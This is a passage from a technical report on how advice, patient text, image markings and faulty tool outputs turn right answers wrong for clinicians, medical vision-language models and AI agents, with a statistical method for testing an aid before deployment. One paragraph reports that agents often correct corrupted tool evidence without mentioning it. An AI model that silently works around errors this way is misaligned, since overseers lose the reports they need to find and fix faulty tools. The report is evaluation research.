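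In the autism study, participants who had not finished their medical training were wrong all four times that the software was wrong, while fully trained clinicians were right four times out of six. Leroy and colleagues found a significant interaction between training and whether the advice was correct. Yet the trained clinicians did slightly worse with correct suggestions than with wrong ones, probably because of chance or the difficulty of the cases.

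Taib's readers had years of practice and still missed cancers they had found without the aid. Experience may protect readers better against a wrong suggestion, which they can examine, than against a missing one. None of these studies tested this directly.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation should let a doctor check the advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning:

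| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant.

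Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this well, because radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. Part of the format's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's errors, but was no longer significant among cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. However, limiting the analysis to those cases also removes many where the format could matter.

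The list of possible diagnoses had the worst results. In the electrocardiogram study, by contrast, four suggestions improved accuracy, as one would expect if a list encourages doctors to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. Their list may not have caused every match between a radiologist's error and GPT-4's, because a scan that misleads GPT-4 may mislead a radiologist in the same way.

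Heatmaps are a weaker kind of explanation. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, points out that they show where the software found something but not why, and that they can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had a heatmap available and still mostly followed the wrong suggestions.

Pesapane's first recommendation is that clinicians form a judgment before opening the AI's output. This should reduce the software's influence, but it may also reduce its benefit. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis and barely helped afterwards. Under this rule, the software would correct fewer of a clinic's errors but also cause fewer new ones, so whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong.

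### From clinicians to AI agents

The same experimental design works for AI agents and is easier to apply to them. An evaluator can give an agent the same case with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, and start each run with no memory of the others. The experiment then needs no six-week wait, and the order of the rounds can't affect the results. The evaluator can also test missing warnings separately from false ones, a distinction that mattered a great deal in Taib's results.

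The causes of these errors in clinicians may not apply to AI models. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes one common explanation, that people become less vigilant after handing part of a task, and the responsibility for it, to a machine. Fatigue and workload can add to this. Taib's readers spent 25 seconds on a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more, and the extra time adds up over a day of screening. A model doesn't tire, and if each case starts in a fresh context, earlier cases don't make later ones harder.

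Some automation bias, however, doesn't depend on the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A general readiness to take advice is easier to imagine in a language model than boredom. Models might also learn human habits from human writing. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes tests of ten cognitive biases motivated by this hypothesis. But a person and a model can make the same mistake for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may not help the other.

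In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that doctors who feel responsible for their own decisions will rely less on the software. Doctors have good reason to feel responsible, because they can face a negligence claim if they follow wrong advice. Telling an AI agent in a prompt that it is accountable might change its answers, but the agent has no licence or career to lose.

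People can also lose skills they stop using. Sánchez reports that experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop. A model with fixed weights can't lose skills this way, so its unaided performance can still serve as a baseline no matter how long it has worked with an aid.

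## Patient history and markings given to models that read medical images

A vision-language model that reads X-rays in a hospital often receives other information with the image. Software may attach the reason for the scan, reports on earlier scans or a draft of the findings, and a doctor may have added arrows or ink marks to the image. Most of this material is correct, but some of it, like the advice that misled clinicians, is wrong, out of date or about another patient.

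Restrepo and colleagues tested how eight models respond when the text and the image conflict. They used 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a research collection that pairs X-rays with radiologists' reports. Half were labeled normal, and half had exactly one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The models had to answer only yes or no to whether each X-ray was abnormal.

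The researchers then replaced either the text or the picture with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. A normal X-ray might come with text about fluid around the lungs, for example. The table gives accuracy for four of the models:

| | Matching text and picture | Text swapped | Picture swapped | Text only | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
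| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |

Medical training didn't prevent the drop. The score of MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine, fell from 76% to 28% when the text was wrong. It scored 81% with text alone, so adding the correct X-ray lowered its score by five points.

Both swaps test the same thing, because each gives the model one patient's picture and another patient's text. After the text swap, GPT-5 gave the picture's diagnosis 18% of the time, and therefore the text's diagnosis 82% of the time. After the picture swap, it again gave the text's diagnosis 82% of the time. The researchers still counted that diagnosis as correct, so GPT-5's steady score there is not a sign of robustness.

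The published negative flip rates understate how often right answers became wrong. Restrepo and colleagues report a rate of 66.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and describe it as a share of the cases the model first got right, which matches their formula. But Gemini's accuracy fell by 66 points, so at least 66% of all cases flipped from right to wrong, or about 80% of those it first got right. Most of the reported rates make sense only as shares of all cases. GPT-5's rate of 61.9% is too low even as a share of all cases, because its accuracy fell by 65 points and the flips can't be fewer than the net loss. Based on the accuracy figures, GPT-5 lost at least 78% of its right answers.

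All of these rates use cases where the model had the correct text as their baseline, but the picture-only score is a better baseline for judging whether text helps. GPT-5 scored 67% with the picture alone, 83% with the correct text added, and 18% with the wrong text added. The drop from 67% to 18% means that the wrong text caused negative flips on at least 49% of all cases.

### Is it a mistake to trust the text?

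Restrepo and colleagues treat the models' behaviour as over-reliance on text, because the picture is the primary evidence in radiology. But there is a good argument that favouring the text was reasonable. Suppose the text is right 83% of the time, GPT-5 reads the picture correctly 67% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the text is right 2.4 times as often as the picture (0.83 × 0.33 compared with 0.67 × 0.17). Someone who knew only these figures should side with the text every time, and would then score 17% on the swapped cases, close to GPT-5's 18%.

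GPT-5's accuracy rises 16 points with correct text and falls 49 points with text that gives the opposite diagnosis, so the text would lower average accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the texts were wrong in this way. Real mix-ups are presumably much rarer, so the text would still raise average accuracy.

The answer key also favours the text, because the study uses CheXpert labels, which an automated program produces from the reports without checking them against the images (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*). The swap study's Methods section describes the text given to the models as the radiologist's report in one place and the patient's clinical history in another. If it was the report, the models were reading the document that the answer came from, and the 83% measures reading comprehension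 more than diagnosis. A full report would probably reveal the answer more than 83% of the time, so the models may have seen only part of it.

Errors in the labels can't explain a fall from 83% to 18%. For *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), a radiologist checked 240 cases from the same collection and found that 26 labels, or 10.8%, needed changing. But labels taken from reports make the text look like a more reliable guide to the patient's condition than it is, and they may make the models look worse at reading images.

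The argument that trusting the text is reasonable has two weaknesses. First, some X-rays are much clearer than others, so a model that weighed its evidence well would rely on the picture when it was clear, and should do better with both sources than with either alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% with both and 83% with text alone, so the picture added nothing measurable. This matters if a hospital wants the model as a second reader, because a model that repeats the report can't catch the report's mistakes. Second, when Restrepo and colleagues told the models to give the picture priority over the text, the results hardly changed, and trusting the text is harder to defend when it goes against the instructions.

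The models could answer only yes or no in this test, so they couldn't say that the text seemed to belong to another patient. Earlier models usually missed such mismatches anyway. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of the cases where a medical image didn't match the clinical text, and GPT-4o detected 8.8%.

### Reading the picture without any text

Lotfinia and colleagues removed all the patient text. They asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed fluid in the lungs, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. A model that uses the image should usually change its answer if the new patient has the opposite label and keep it if the label is the same.

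Three of the five vision-language models, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma 1.5 4B, changed about half of their right answers when the label was opposite and about a quarter when it was the same. Mistral Small 4 changed about 15% in either case. LLaVA-Med 7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question.

Ordinary accuracy did not reveal these differences. A language model that received no pictures scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, more than LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4. It scored 91.8% on questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered yes. On questions that depended on the picture, where giving the same answer every time would score 50%, the best vision-language model scored 63.4%. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored 50–73%, though the radiologists saw sharper images.

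Some models can get information from an X-ray without other information, but they do it poorly. GPT-5's 67% with images alone is consistent with this. When it also gets text, it seems to stop using the images.

The models' confidence scores did little to reveal these problems. Lotfinia and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its answer. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0% across systems. They also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding, which changed some of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers. The model's original confidence was 82.3% for the correct answers that changed and 93.5% for those that stayed the same. High confidence therefore doesn't show that an answer depends on the relevant part of the image. The study did not add patient text, so it can't show whether a misleading history raises confidence further.

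*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in small models. Replacing the picture with a similar one lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical question sets, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The researchers then trained a model with an extra reward for changing its answer when a similar picture had a different correct answer. Its accuracy on 400 medical questions rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, but the share of answers that stayed the same when the pictures were scrambled also rose, from 52% to 70%. The higher accuracy may not mean that the model had learned to use the pictures better, and the training and test sets also overlapped.

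### Old reports in the patient's file

Restrepo and colleagues also ran a less extreme test than supplying wrong text about the current scan. They kept the correct text and picture and added up to five earlier reports. With all five added, accuracy fell from 86% to 84% for GPT-5, from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5. Medical training again did not consistently protect models. MedGemma fell from 84% to 80%, but the newer MedGemma 1.5 fell from 85% to 71%.

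Only some of these reports are irrelevant, although the researchers apply that word to all of them. GPT-5 wrote reports of brain scans, abdominal scans, wrist ultrasounds, knee X-rays and earlier chest X-rays. It was instructed to make every report normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. An earlier chest X-ray with the opposite result is relevant to the patient, even though it shouldn't decide what the current one shows. The test therefore measures resistance to misleading history as well as to irrelevant information.

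The strongest models' small losses are encouraging, but they don't show that these models checked the image. A model could also have ignored the old reports by relying only on the correct current text, which was still available. Some of the weakest models' losses may have little to do with what the reports contained. Janus-Pro lost up to 21% of its right answers on the study's measure, but its answers also varied widely when the researchers only reworded the question.

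Irrelevant passages can make a question-answering model decline to answer a question it would otherwise get right. The models here had to say yes or no, so every correct answer they lost became a wrong diagnosis.

### True and false notes, and arrows

Lee, Kim and Choi first tested models on X-rays alone, so their experiment measures negative flips directly. For each of the 240 X-rays, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible wrong one. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, picked one of 12 labels for each image. They were then given the same image with one added item, which was either accurate or misleading. For example, a misleading note described the wrong finding, and a misleading arrow pointed away from the correct one.

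The table covers only cases that a model had answered correctly from the picture, averaged over the ten models:

| Added item | Right answers lost, true version | Right answers lost, misleading version | Share of those losses that matched the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the scan | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
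| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Misleading text usually led the models to the specific mistake it suggested, while misleading pictures and arrows produced more scattered errors. Arrows seldom produced the error the radiologist intended, perhaps because an arrow marks a place without naming a disease. Earlier X-rays hurt performance by similar amounts whether they were true or misleading, so most of that loss probably came from adding any second picture.

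The losses from true material are hard to interpret. The models lost 42.4% of their right answers when an arrow pointed at the right place. But they were correct on only 8.3% to 35.8% of the X-rays to begin with, and guessing among 12 labels would give 8.3%. Many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a small change in the input can easily overturn. Each model also ran only once, and the researchers did not test the effect of adding something meaningless. A real earlier report can describe findings that have since changed, so a "true" item did not always support the correct answer.

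Lucky guesses can't explain the difference between true and false notes, because they are equally likely with either. GPT-5.5 was correct on 30.4% of all cases with the picture alone, 70.8% with a true note and 10.8% with a false one. By the earlier arithmetic, notes would still improve its accuracy on average until about two-thirds of them were false. The threshold is this high partly because the true notes came from the current report and contained the answer.

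In a pilot test, misleading text changed fewer of GPT-5.5's answers when the prompt alerted the model to possible conflicts. Restrepo and colleagues had no such success with an instruction to put the picture first. Warning a model that the text may be wrong is perhaps more useful than telling it how to rank its sources, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Ink beside a harmless mole

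Some marks are meant for people and reach the model by accident. Dermatologists often draw on the skin beside a mole they intend to remove, and the ink then appears in the photograph. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this affects a skin-cancer classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs. The percentages correspond to these counts:

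| | Harmless moles correctly cleared | Melanomas detected |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 22 of 23 |
| Ink | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 23 of 23 |
| Ink cropped out | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 23 of 23 |

The ink caused at least 41 negative flips and helped the classifier detect one more melanoma. It did both by raising the classifier's reported probability of melanoma, so the false alarms appeared more certain than the classifier's judgments of the same moles without ink. The researchers suggest that ink appeared beside melanomas more often than beside harmless moles in the training photographs.

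The classifier still usually scored melanomas higher than harmless moles, though the chance of this for a random pair fell from 96.9% to 92.2%. A clinic that inked every mole could therefore remove many of the false alarms by raising the score needed for an alarm. This wouldn't work as well in a clinic that inked only some moles, because a threshold suited to inked moles would be too high for the rest.

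Cropping worked better than leaving the skin unmarked, which suggests that the surroundings contained other distractions. Later work supports this. *OASIS* (2026) cites evidence that scale bars at the edge of a photograph also raise false alarms. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a classifier trained on photographs with the lesion erased that still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists. However, Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification Under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, found that training on whole images worked better than training on the lesion alone, even though they confirmed that classifiers are especially sensitive to ink, rulers and patches.

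The problem also affects models that take text and images. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) added blue and purple dots to generated pictures of skin, which made a small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B, more likely to output "malignant". When the prompt included a few worked examples, the effect disappeared for lighter skin but remained for darker skin. A developer who tested the prompt only on lighter skin would have concluded that the examples had solved the problem.

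The same researchers found that a model judging whether chest X-rays were abnormal relied on pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Like ink or a written report, these show that a doctor already thought something was wrong, so a model can use them to reach the doctor's conclusion without finding the disease. Janizek and colleagues needed access to the models' internal calculations to find such cues, so they could not run the same search on commercial models.

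## How to test an aid before deployment

Janizek and colleagues had to look inside their models to find the accidental cues that influenced them. A developer who adds an aid on purpose has an easier job, because they can remove, change or falsify the aid and run the agent again on the same tasks. Published results can't replace this test, because aids that helped one model have often harmed another. The developer needs results for the agent, aid and kind of task they will deploy.

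### Listing what could go wrong

The test starts with a list of the claims in the aid and the ways each could mislead the agent. Suppose a customer-service agent handles refund requests and can open the company's full policy. To save time, the developer adds one line to each request: "Opened headphones: refund within 30 days." That line could be:

- wrong, because the policy allows only 14 days
- stale, because the company shortened the limit last month
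- irrelevant, because the customer bought a gift card
- contrary to the task, because the instructions for this order are to offer an exchange

Bug reports are a good source of realistic faults. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists faults in agents' tools, some with links to public reports. Some tools return plausible but incorrect data, some return outdated data, and some report success without having changed anything. The agent gets no error message in any of these cases.

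*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts a tool's error as critical only if it makes the task's result worse. If a household robot has to fetch a tomato, an object detector that labels the tomato as an apple ruins the task, while a mislabelled loaf of bread makes no difference. The developer can therefore focus testing on the claims that affect the agent's decision.

### Five versions of every task

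The agent then attempts every task under each of five conditions: no aid, a correct aid, an irrelevant aid, a wrong aid, and a correct aid in a different style. For example, if the refund limit is 30 days, it might be 60 in the wrong aid, and the restyled aid might put the correct limit after the request instead of before it.

The correct version shows how many failures the aid fixes, and the wrong version shows how many right answers it turns wrong. The irrelevant version shows whether extra text does harm regardless of content. The restyled version shows whether the results depend on presentation, as they did with the marker styles. Feng and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of their images and compared two styles on each, to separate the effect of style from chance in which images were tested. They treated a difference between styles as real if the middle 95% of the differences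 across samples excluded zero.

Tests should also present the same wrong aid in different ways. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took misleading clues that had made models abandon right answers and inserted them into differently worded prompts. On average across three models, the clue overturned the right answer in 49.8% of cases when the prompt presented it as a tool's output and in 69.2% when the prompt invited the model to reflect. Adding an instruction that limited the authority of the tool's output reduced the rate to 19.1%. Because the study used only clues that had already misled models, these rates show how much the framing matters, but not how often such clues succeed in general.

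When an agent is tested with and without an aid, everything else must stay the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment that would have given one version of the agent a modified copy of the code and the other the original. The tasks had the same names, but because the code differed, comparing them one by one would have been invalid.

The developer should also record whether the agent used the aid. In one of Jarmak's trial tasks, the agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool the task was supposed to test. Jarmak dropped the task, and recommends setting the rule for such exclusions before looking at the results. But an aid can affect the agent without being opened, as when the skill descriptions seem to have changed an answer about customs duties. Tank and Nama attribute 70 of the 243 losses on their spreadsheet tasks to skills the agent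 never opened. They recommend testing the agent with no skills, with the descriptions alone, and with the full skills. The developer should therefore keep tasks on which the agent did not open the aid in the overall count, even if the developer also reports the other tasks separately.

### Chance flips

An agent can fail a task it solved an hour earlier, with nothing changed in between. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear link to the model's size or developer, so a team can't assume its agent has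 the same rate as another.

Coding agents are also inconsistent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran agents ten times each on 500 real software problems (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026). The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, including 15.5% that it solved every time. If the outcome on one of the other 37.4% changes after an aid is added, the aid may not be the cause.

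Developers often try to remove this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to zero. The coding agents' scores still varied about as much as before. In the clinical study, three of four models running on a local computer became fully consistent, but a model hosted by an outside company did not. Zero temperature also lowered one coding agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a test at that setting is only useful if the agent will run that way in practice.

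A better method is to run the version without the aid at least twice, to measure how many answers change by chance. In the invented example of 1,000 tasks from the start of this report, 50 right answers became wrong with the aid and 130 wrong answers became right. If two runs without the aid differ by 30 right-to-wrong flips, the aid caused about 20 of the 50. Chance should produce about as many flips in the other direction, so the aid caused about 100 of the 130 wrong-to-right flips. The net gain is still 80 tasks.

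The estimate of 20 is probably low. Where the aid makes an unreliable agent reliable, it prevents some chance failures, so chance may account for fewer than 30 of the 50.

It is important to count the two directions separately. Suppose an agent solves each of a set of tasks half the time. Two runs without the aid will differ on 50% of the tasks, with 25% going in each direction. If the aid lowers the success rate to 40%, a run without it and a run with it will still differ on 50% of the tasks, but 30% will go from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general formula for a single task:

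chance that two runs differ = average of the chances for two runs without the aid and two runs with it + (change in success rate)²

A change of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01. An aid can therefore do real damage without raising the total number of flips above what chance would produce.

Repeating only the runs without the aid saves money, but it assumes that the aid doesn't change how much the agent's results vary from run to run. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran its baseline agents three times and some of the modified ones once. The assumption is risky for an aid that makes the agent more consistent on some tasks and confuses it on others.

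### Grading and reporting

The check on the agent's answers must be independent of the aid, which it was not when an analyser graded its own advice. Jarmak applies the same rule to an agent's memory, because notes written by software that has seen the correct answers may contain those answers.

A grader can also produce false flips if the aid changes the form of the answers. In one of Tank and Nama's spreadsheet tasks, the agent had to list the entries that began with "PK". Without skills, it wrote a formula that the grader could calculate, and all nine cells passed. With skills, it wrote a different formula that was also correct, but the grader couldn't calculate it and failed all nine. Across the skill libraries, 663 failed tasks had a formula in the graded cells. When Tank and Nama recalculated them in a full spreadsheet program, 226 were correct.

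It helps to read the flips before counting them. Dong and colleagues began with 315 apparent failures caused by skills and kept 125 after removing duplicates, cases with too little evidence, and cases where the grader was probably at fault.

The results for each version should include negative flips, positive flips and abstentions. They should separate negative flips that cause a delay from those that cause a loss. For example, a refund agent that passes a valid claim to a supervisor delays the refund, while one that rejects the claim causes the customer a loss. The results should also include the agent's confidence on its new errors and on the same tasks without the aid.

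An example from Zhao and colleagues shows why both figures are useful. A multiple-choice question asked how many ways there are to choose 82 items from 85. The answer is 98,770, which is also the number of ways to choose 3 items from 85. Without tools, the model gave a probability of 99% to the correct option, which included both the number and the equivalent expression. It then ran a Python program that confirmed both were correct, but switched to an option that contained only the number, again at 99%. A developer who saw only the second figure would have no sign that a correct tool result had led the model to abandon a right answer.

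Models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they gave after using tools. When the evidence was irrelevant or contradicted the answer, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 80% in 98.2% of cases. The figure includes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure new errors alone.

### Is the difference real?

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two versions of an agent on the same pass-or-fail tasks. It ignores the tasks on which both versions pass or both fail. If the aid makes no difference, each remaining task is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The chance of a split at least that uneven in nine tosses is:

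p = 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 2⁹ = 20 ÷ 512 = 0.039

The 1 is the number of ways to get no breaks, the 9 is the number of ways to get exactly one, and the 2 accounts for equally uneven results in the other direction. A result below 0.05 is conventionally called significant.

In the invented example of 1,000 tasks, the aid fixed 130 and broke 50, so p is far below one in a million. This is strong evidence that the aid helps on balance, but the test doesn't show whether the aid causes new errors. An aid that fixed 50 tasks and broke 50 would give p = 1, the highest possible value, whether chance or the aid caused the changes. In one of Tank and Nama's comparisons, a library fixed 45 tasks and broke 41, which gives p = 0.75.

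To test for new errors, the developer can compare the run with the aid against the second run without it. Of the 700 tasks that the first run solved, the second run failed 30 and the run with the aid failed 50. If the two runs have no failures in common, McNemar's test on 50 against 30 gives a p-value of about 0.03. If they share ten failures, the comparison is 40 against 20, and p is about 0.01. The evidence that the aid causes new errors is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it helps, even with 1,000 tasks.

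Results near the significance threshold need care because they can depend on which version of a test is used. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparison that was significant with an approximate test (p = 0.049) but not with the exact one (p = 0.054). Testing many aids or styles also makes a lucky result more likely. Five of Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons were significant by the usual standard, but only three remained so after they corrected for the number of tests.

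A small test can also miss new errors entirely. If the true rate of new errors is r, the chance of seeing none in 300 tasks is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when r is 1%. Zero new errors in 300 tasks is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%. When a test finds no new errors, three divided by the number of tasks gives roughly the highest rate compatible with that result, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without a new error.

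Whether to add more tasks or more repeat runs depends on the source of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, a model's inconsistency on the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. Averaging several runs can therefore make a comparison much more precise, though it may take many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling two coding agents apart on a single task would take 39 to 113 runs of each. But more runs won't reveal a fault that affects only a kind of task missing from the test.

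### Is the aid worth using?

The decision depends on how often the aid is wrong in real use. The developer has to measure this separately because they chose how many wrong aids to include in the test. For the same reason, the average result over a set with 30% wrong suggestions, as in the mammography study, is a poor guide to the effect of an aid that is rarely wrong.

Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time alone. A correct aid repairs 30% of the answers that would otherwise be wrong, and a wrong aid spoils 45% of those that would otherwise be right. If w is the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, then:

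change in accuracy = (1 − w) × 0.30 × 0.30 − w × 0.70 × 0.45

The first part is the repairs and the second is the new errors. If the aid is wrong 4% of the time, it repairs 8.6% of all tasks and causes new errors on 1.3%, so accuracy rises by 7.4 percentage points. The aid breaks even when it is wrong 22% of the time.

This calculation assumes that a new error is no worse than an old one. If a new error does ten times as much harm as a repair does good, the break-even point falls to 2.8%. An aid that is wrong 4% of the time would then be harmful overall, even though it raises accuracy by 7.4 points.

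The two break-even points require different amounts of checking. If a developer inspects 100 real examples of the aid and finds four wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%. That whole range is below 22%, but it includes 2.8%.

The calculation also assumes that a correct aid never turns a right answer wrong, but several of the earlier studies contradict this. Even a small rate matters because most aids are correct. If correct aids turn 1.1% of otherwise right answers wrong, new errors rise from 1.3% to 2.0% of all tasks. With the tenfold weighting, the break-even point falls from 2.8% to about 0.4%. If the rate is above 1.3%, the aid isn't worth using at that weighting, even if it is never wrong.

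The formula also assumes that the aid is wrong equally often on tasks the agent solves alone and tasks it doesn't. If the aid is wrong mainly on tasks the agent would fail anyway, it causes fewer new errors than the formula predicts. The developer can check this by measuring w separately for the two groups.

### What happens when a tool is wrong

The 45% in this example is invented, but fault-injection studies, in which researchers deliberately corrupt a tool's output, measure similar quantities. In an early one, the broken-calculator experiment, Sun and colleagues gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's output, which was either correct or had a changed digit, a wrong sign or the wrong number of digits.

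With a broken calculator, accuracy fell to as much as 47% below the model's best result without one. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Warning them that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. With step-by-step reasoning, the warning raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5, from 60% to 84% for Command-R+, and from 86% to 89% for GPT-4.

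In a second experiment, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result. After a warning, some smaller models that had accepted too many wrong results rejected too many correct ones. A developer who tested the warning only with a broken tool would have missed this problem.

More recent agents can often recover from a single error. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, started from runs in which agents had correctly answered HotpotQA questions. In 3,175 runs with three models, the researchers corrupted one important tool output, then let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. Of the runs they judged, 87.5% still ended with the correct answer, but 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%. The agents often noticed missing or obviously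 irrelevant evidence, but usually missed wrong evidence that was fluently written.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the agents could search again with working tools and may have known some answers from memory. An aid with a built-in mistake, such as a linter rule that is wrong for a project, will repeat the mistake each time the agent uses it. Silent recoveries are also a concern, because if an agent corrects an error without mentioning it, the people monitoring it won't learn that the tool needs repair, and the next agent may not recover.

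Some of the 12.5% that failed might have failed even without the corruption, because an agent that succeeded once can fail on a second attempt. The fair comparison is with runs that continue from the same point with the original output.

Other studies give different rates. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images. When the agent's answer was right just before a tool call and the tool's output was wrong, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Using 13.9% instead of 45% in the deployment example raises the break-even point from 22% to 48%, or from 2.8% to 8.5% with the tenfold cost. Whether the aid is worth using can therefore depend on the rate the developer measures for their own agent.

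The kind of fault also matters. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) added mistaken tool calls to agents' histories and let the agents continue. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by only 0.1 percentage points after a call to the wrong tool, but by 13.0 after a call to the right tool with a wrong value, such as a search for the wrong date. The second mistake is harder to see because the tool returns a normal answer to a different question. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score by 13.6 points, so having ten times as many parameters barely reduced the loss.

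Using a stronger model therefore does not reliably fix the problem, although GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points in the same test. *When Tools Fail*, a 2026 benchmark of tool faults, found that as models got larger, their fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly than their ordinary task performance.

### Choosing a fix

If the test shows too many new errors, the developer can filter the aid, restyle it, make the agent justify following it, or withhold it. The table shows invented effects for some of these fixes in the deployment example, with an aid that is wrong 4% of the time. The last column counts each new error ten times.

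| | Repairs | New errors | Change in accuracy | With tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 8.6% | 1.3% | +7.4 | −4.0 |
| Filter that stops 70% of wrong aids and 10% of correct ones | 7.8% | 0.4% | +7.4 | +4.0 |
| Filter that stops 70% of wrong aids and 45% of correct ones | 4.8% | 0.4% | +4.4 | +1.0 |
| Warning that halves the harm from wrong aids and cuts repairs from 30% to 25% | 7.2% | 0.6% | +6.6 | +0.9 |
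| Withholding the aid on 80% of tasks the agent would get right and 30% of those it would get wrong | 6.0% | 0.3% | +5.8 | +3.5 |
| Withholding it always | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The first filter prevents 70% of the new errors but leaves accuracy unchanged, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see no reason to install it. The second filter blocks correct aids as often as Liu and Gao's checking model rejected true concerns about code. This prevents almost half of the repairs, but the filter is still better than none if new errors are very harmful.

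A filter is suitable when an aid does harm mainly by being wrong and something other than the aid can reveal the mistake. In the refund example, software could compare the added line with the current policy. If correct aids also make answers worse, a filter won't be enough, and the developer should try another style or withhold the aid.

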